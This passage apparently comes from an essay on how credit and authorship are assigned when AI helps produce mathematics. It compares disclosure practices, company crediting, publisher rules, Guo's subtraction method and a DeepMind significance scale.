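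Disclosure rates depend on authors' honesty as well as their use of AI. Caparelli Piochi, in *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, cites an estimate that AI had helped with 9% to 16% of computer science papers in 2023 and 2024, when fewer than 3% disclosed it. Part of the increase in mathematics could therefore come from people becoming more open. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals to require detailed statements and begins with his own, which lists fact-checking, finding words and building the bibliography among the tasks he gave an AI. This is far more informative than "AI was used", but it still relies on the author's account.

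Most of the famous results of 2026 came from AI companies, which credit them in different ways. OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem lists only "OpenAI" as author. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected to singling out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof, because the whole company had contributed. Quanta reports that Anthropic lists Claude as an author. According to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, he said he had worked with Claude. The proof came with 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The check establishes that the proof is correct, but not who found it.

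The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which thousands of mathematicians have signed and the International Mathematical Union endorses, by contrast reserves credit for humans. Most publishers also bar AI from authorship, reasoning that software cannot take responsibility for a paper. It is sensible to require authors to take responsibility for a result, but that is different from having produced it. A mathematician could check every line of a proof that an AI found alone, and take responsibility for any mistakes, without having contributed an idea.

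Readers can no longer assume that authors have even checked their own arguments. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes the traditional norm that authors understand their argument and have verified it themselves, and warns that people can now prompt an AI for arguments they can neither understand nor verify.

*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes measuring the human share of a mathematics paper by subtracting every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. What remains is the human contribution, such as a decisive observation, a new concept or the choice of problem. This is T − A applied to a proof, and it has the same difficulty with the baseline. A lemma that earned credit in January may earn none in June because a new model can prove it. The choice of problem is also hard to measure this way, since testing whether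 an AI can reproduce a proof requires telling it what to prove.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind suggest a scale in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. A letter records whether the work was primarily human, a collaboration or essentially autonomous, and a number from 0 to 4 records the result's significance. The letter describes what happened, unlike Guo's subtraction, which concerns what could have happened without the person.

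The DeepMind scale and Guo's method can give different results for the same proof. Suppose a mathematician suggests the key substitution and an AI completes the argument. This is a collaboration on the DeepMind scale, but under Guo's method the mathematician gets no credit for the substitution if the AI would have found it by itself an hour later. Both results are reasonable, because the scale concerns coordination and Guo's method concerns the effect of removing the human. A hiring committee that wants to know whether a candidate has good ideas should prefer the DeepMind scale, and a funder deciding whether the next proof needs a mathematician should prefer Guo's method.

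AI companies can also get credit for work that people did. When students at the California Institute of Technology planned a 40-hour contest to solve open problems with AI, several thousand people signed a letter against it. One of their fears was that AI companies would take credit for the students' work, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The organisers later changed the goal to finding new proofs of old results, and Anthropic and OpenAI are no longer sponsors.

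Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, recommend that employers rely less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examination. Assessing candidates this way is close to a withdrawal test if they can't use AI during the assessment. It would expose someone who can't explain the proof they submitted, and it measures understanding, which a department may care about more than how one paper was produced. It would not show who found the proof, since a candidate could have learned every step from the AI that discovered it.
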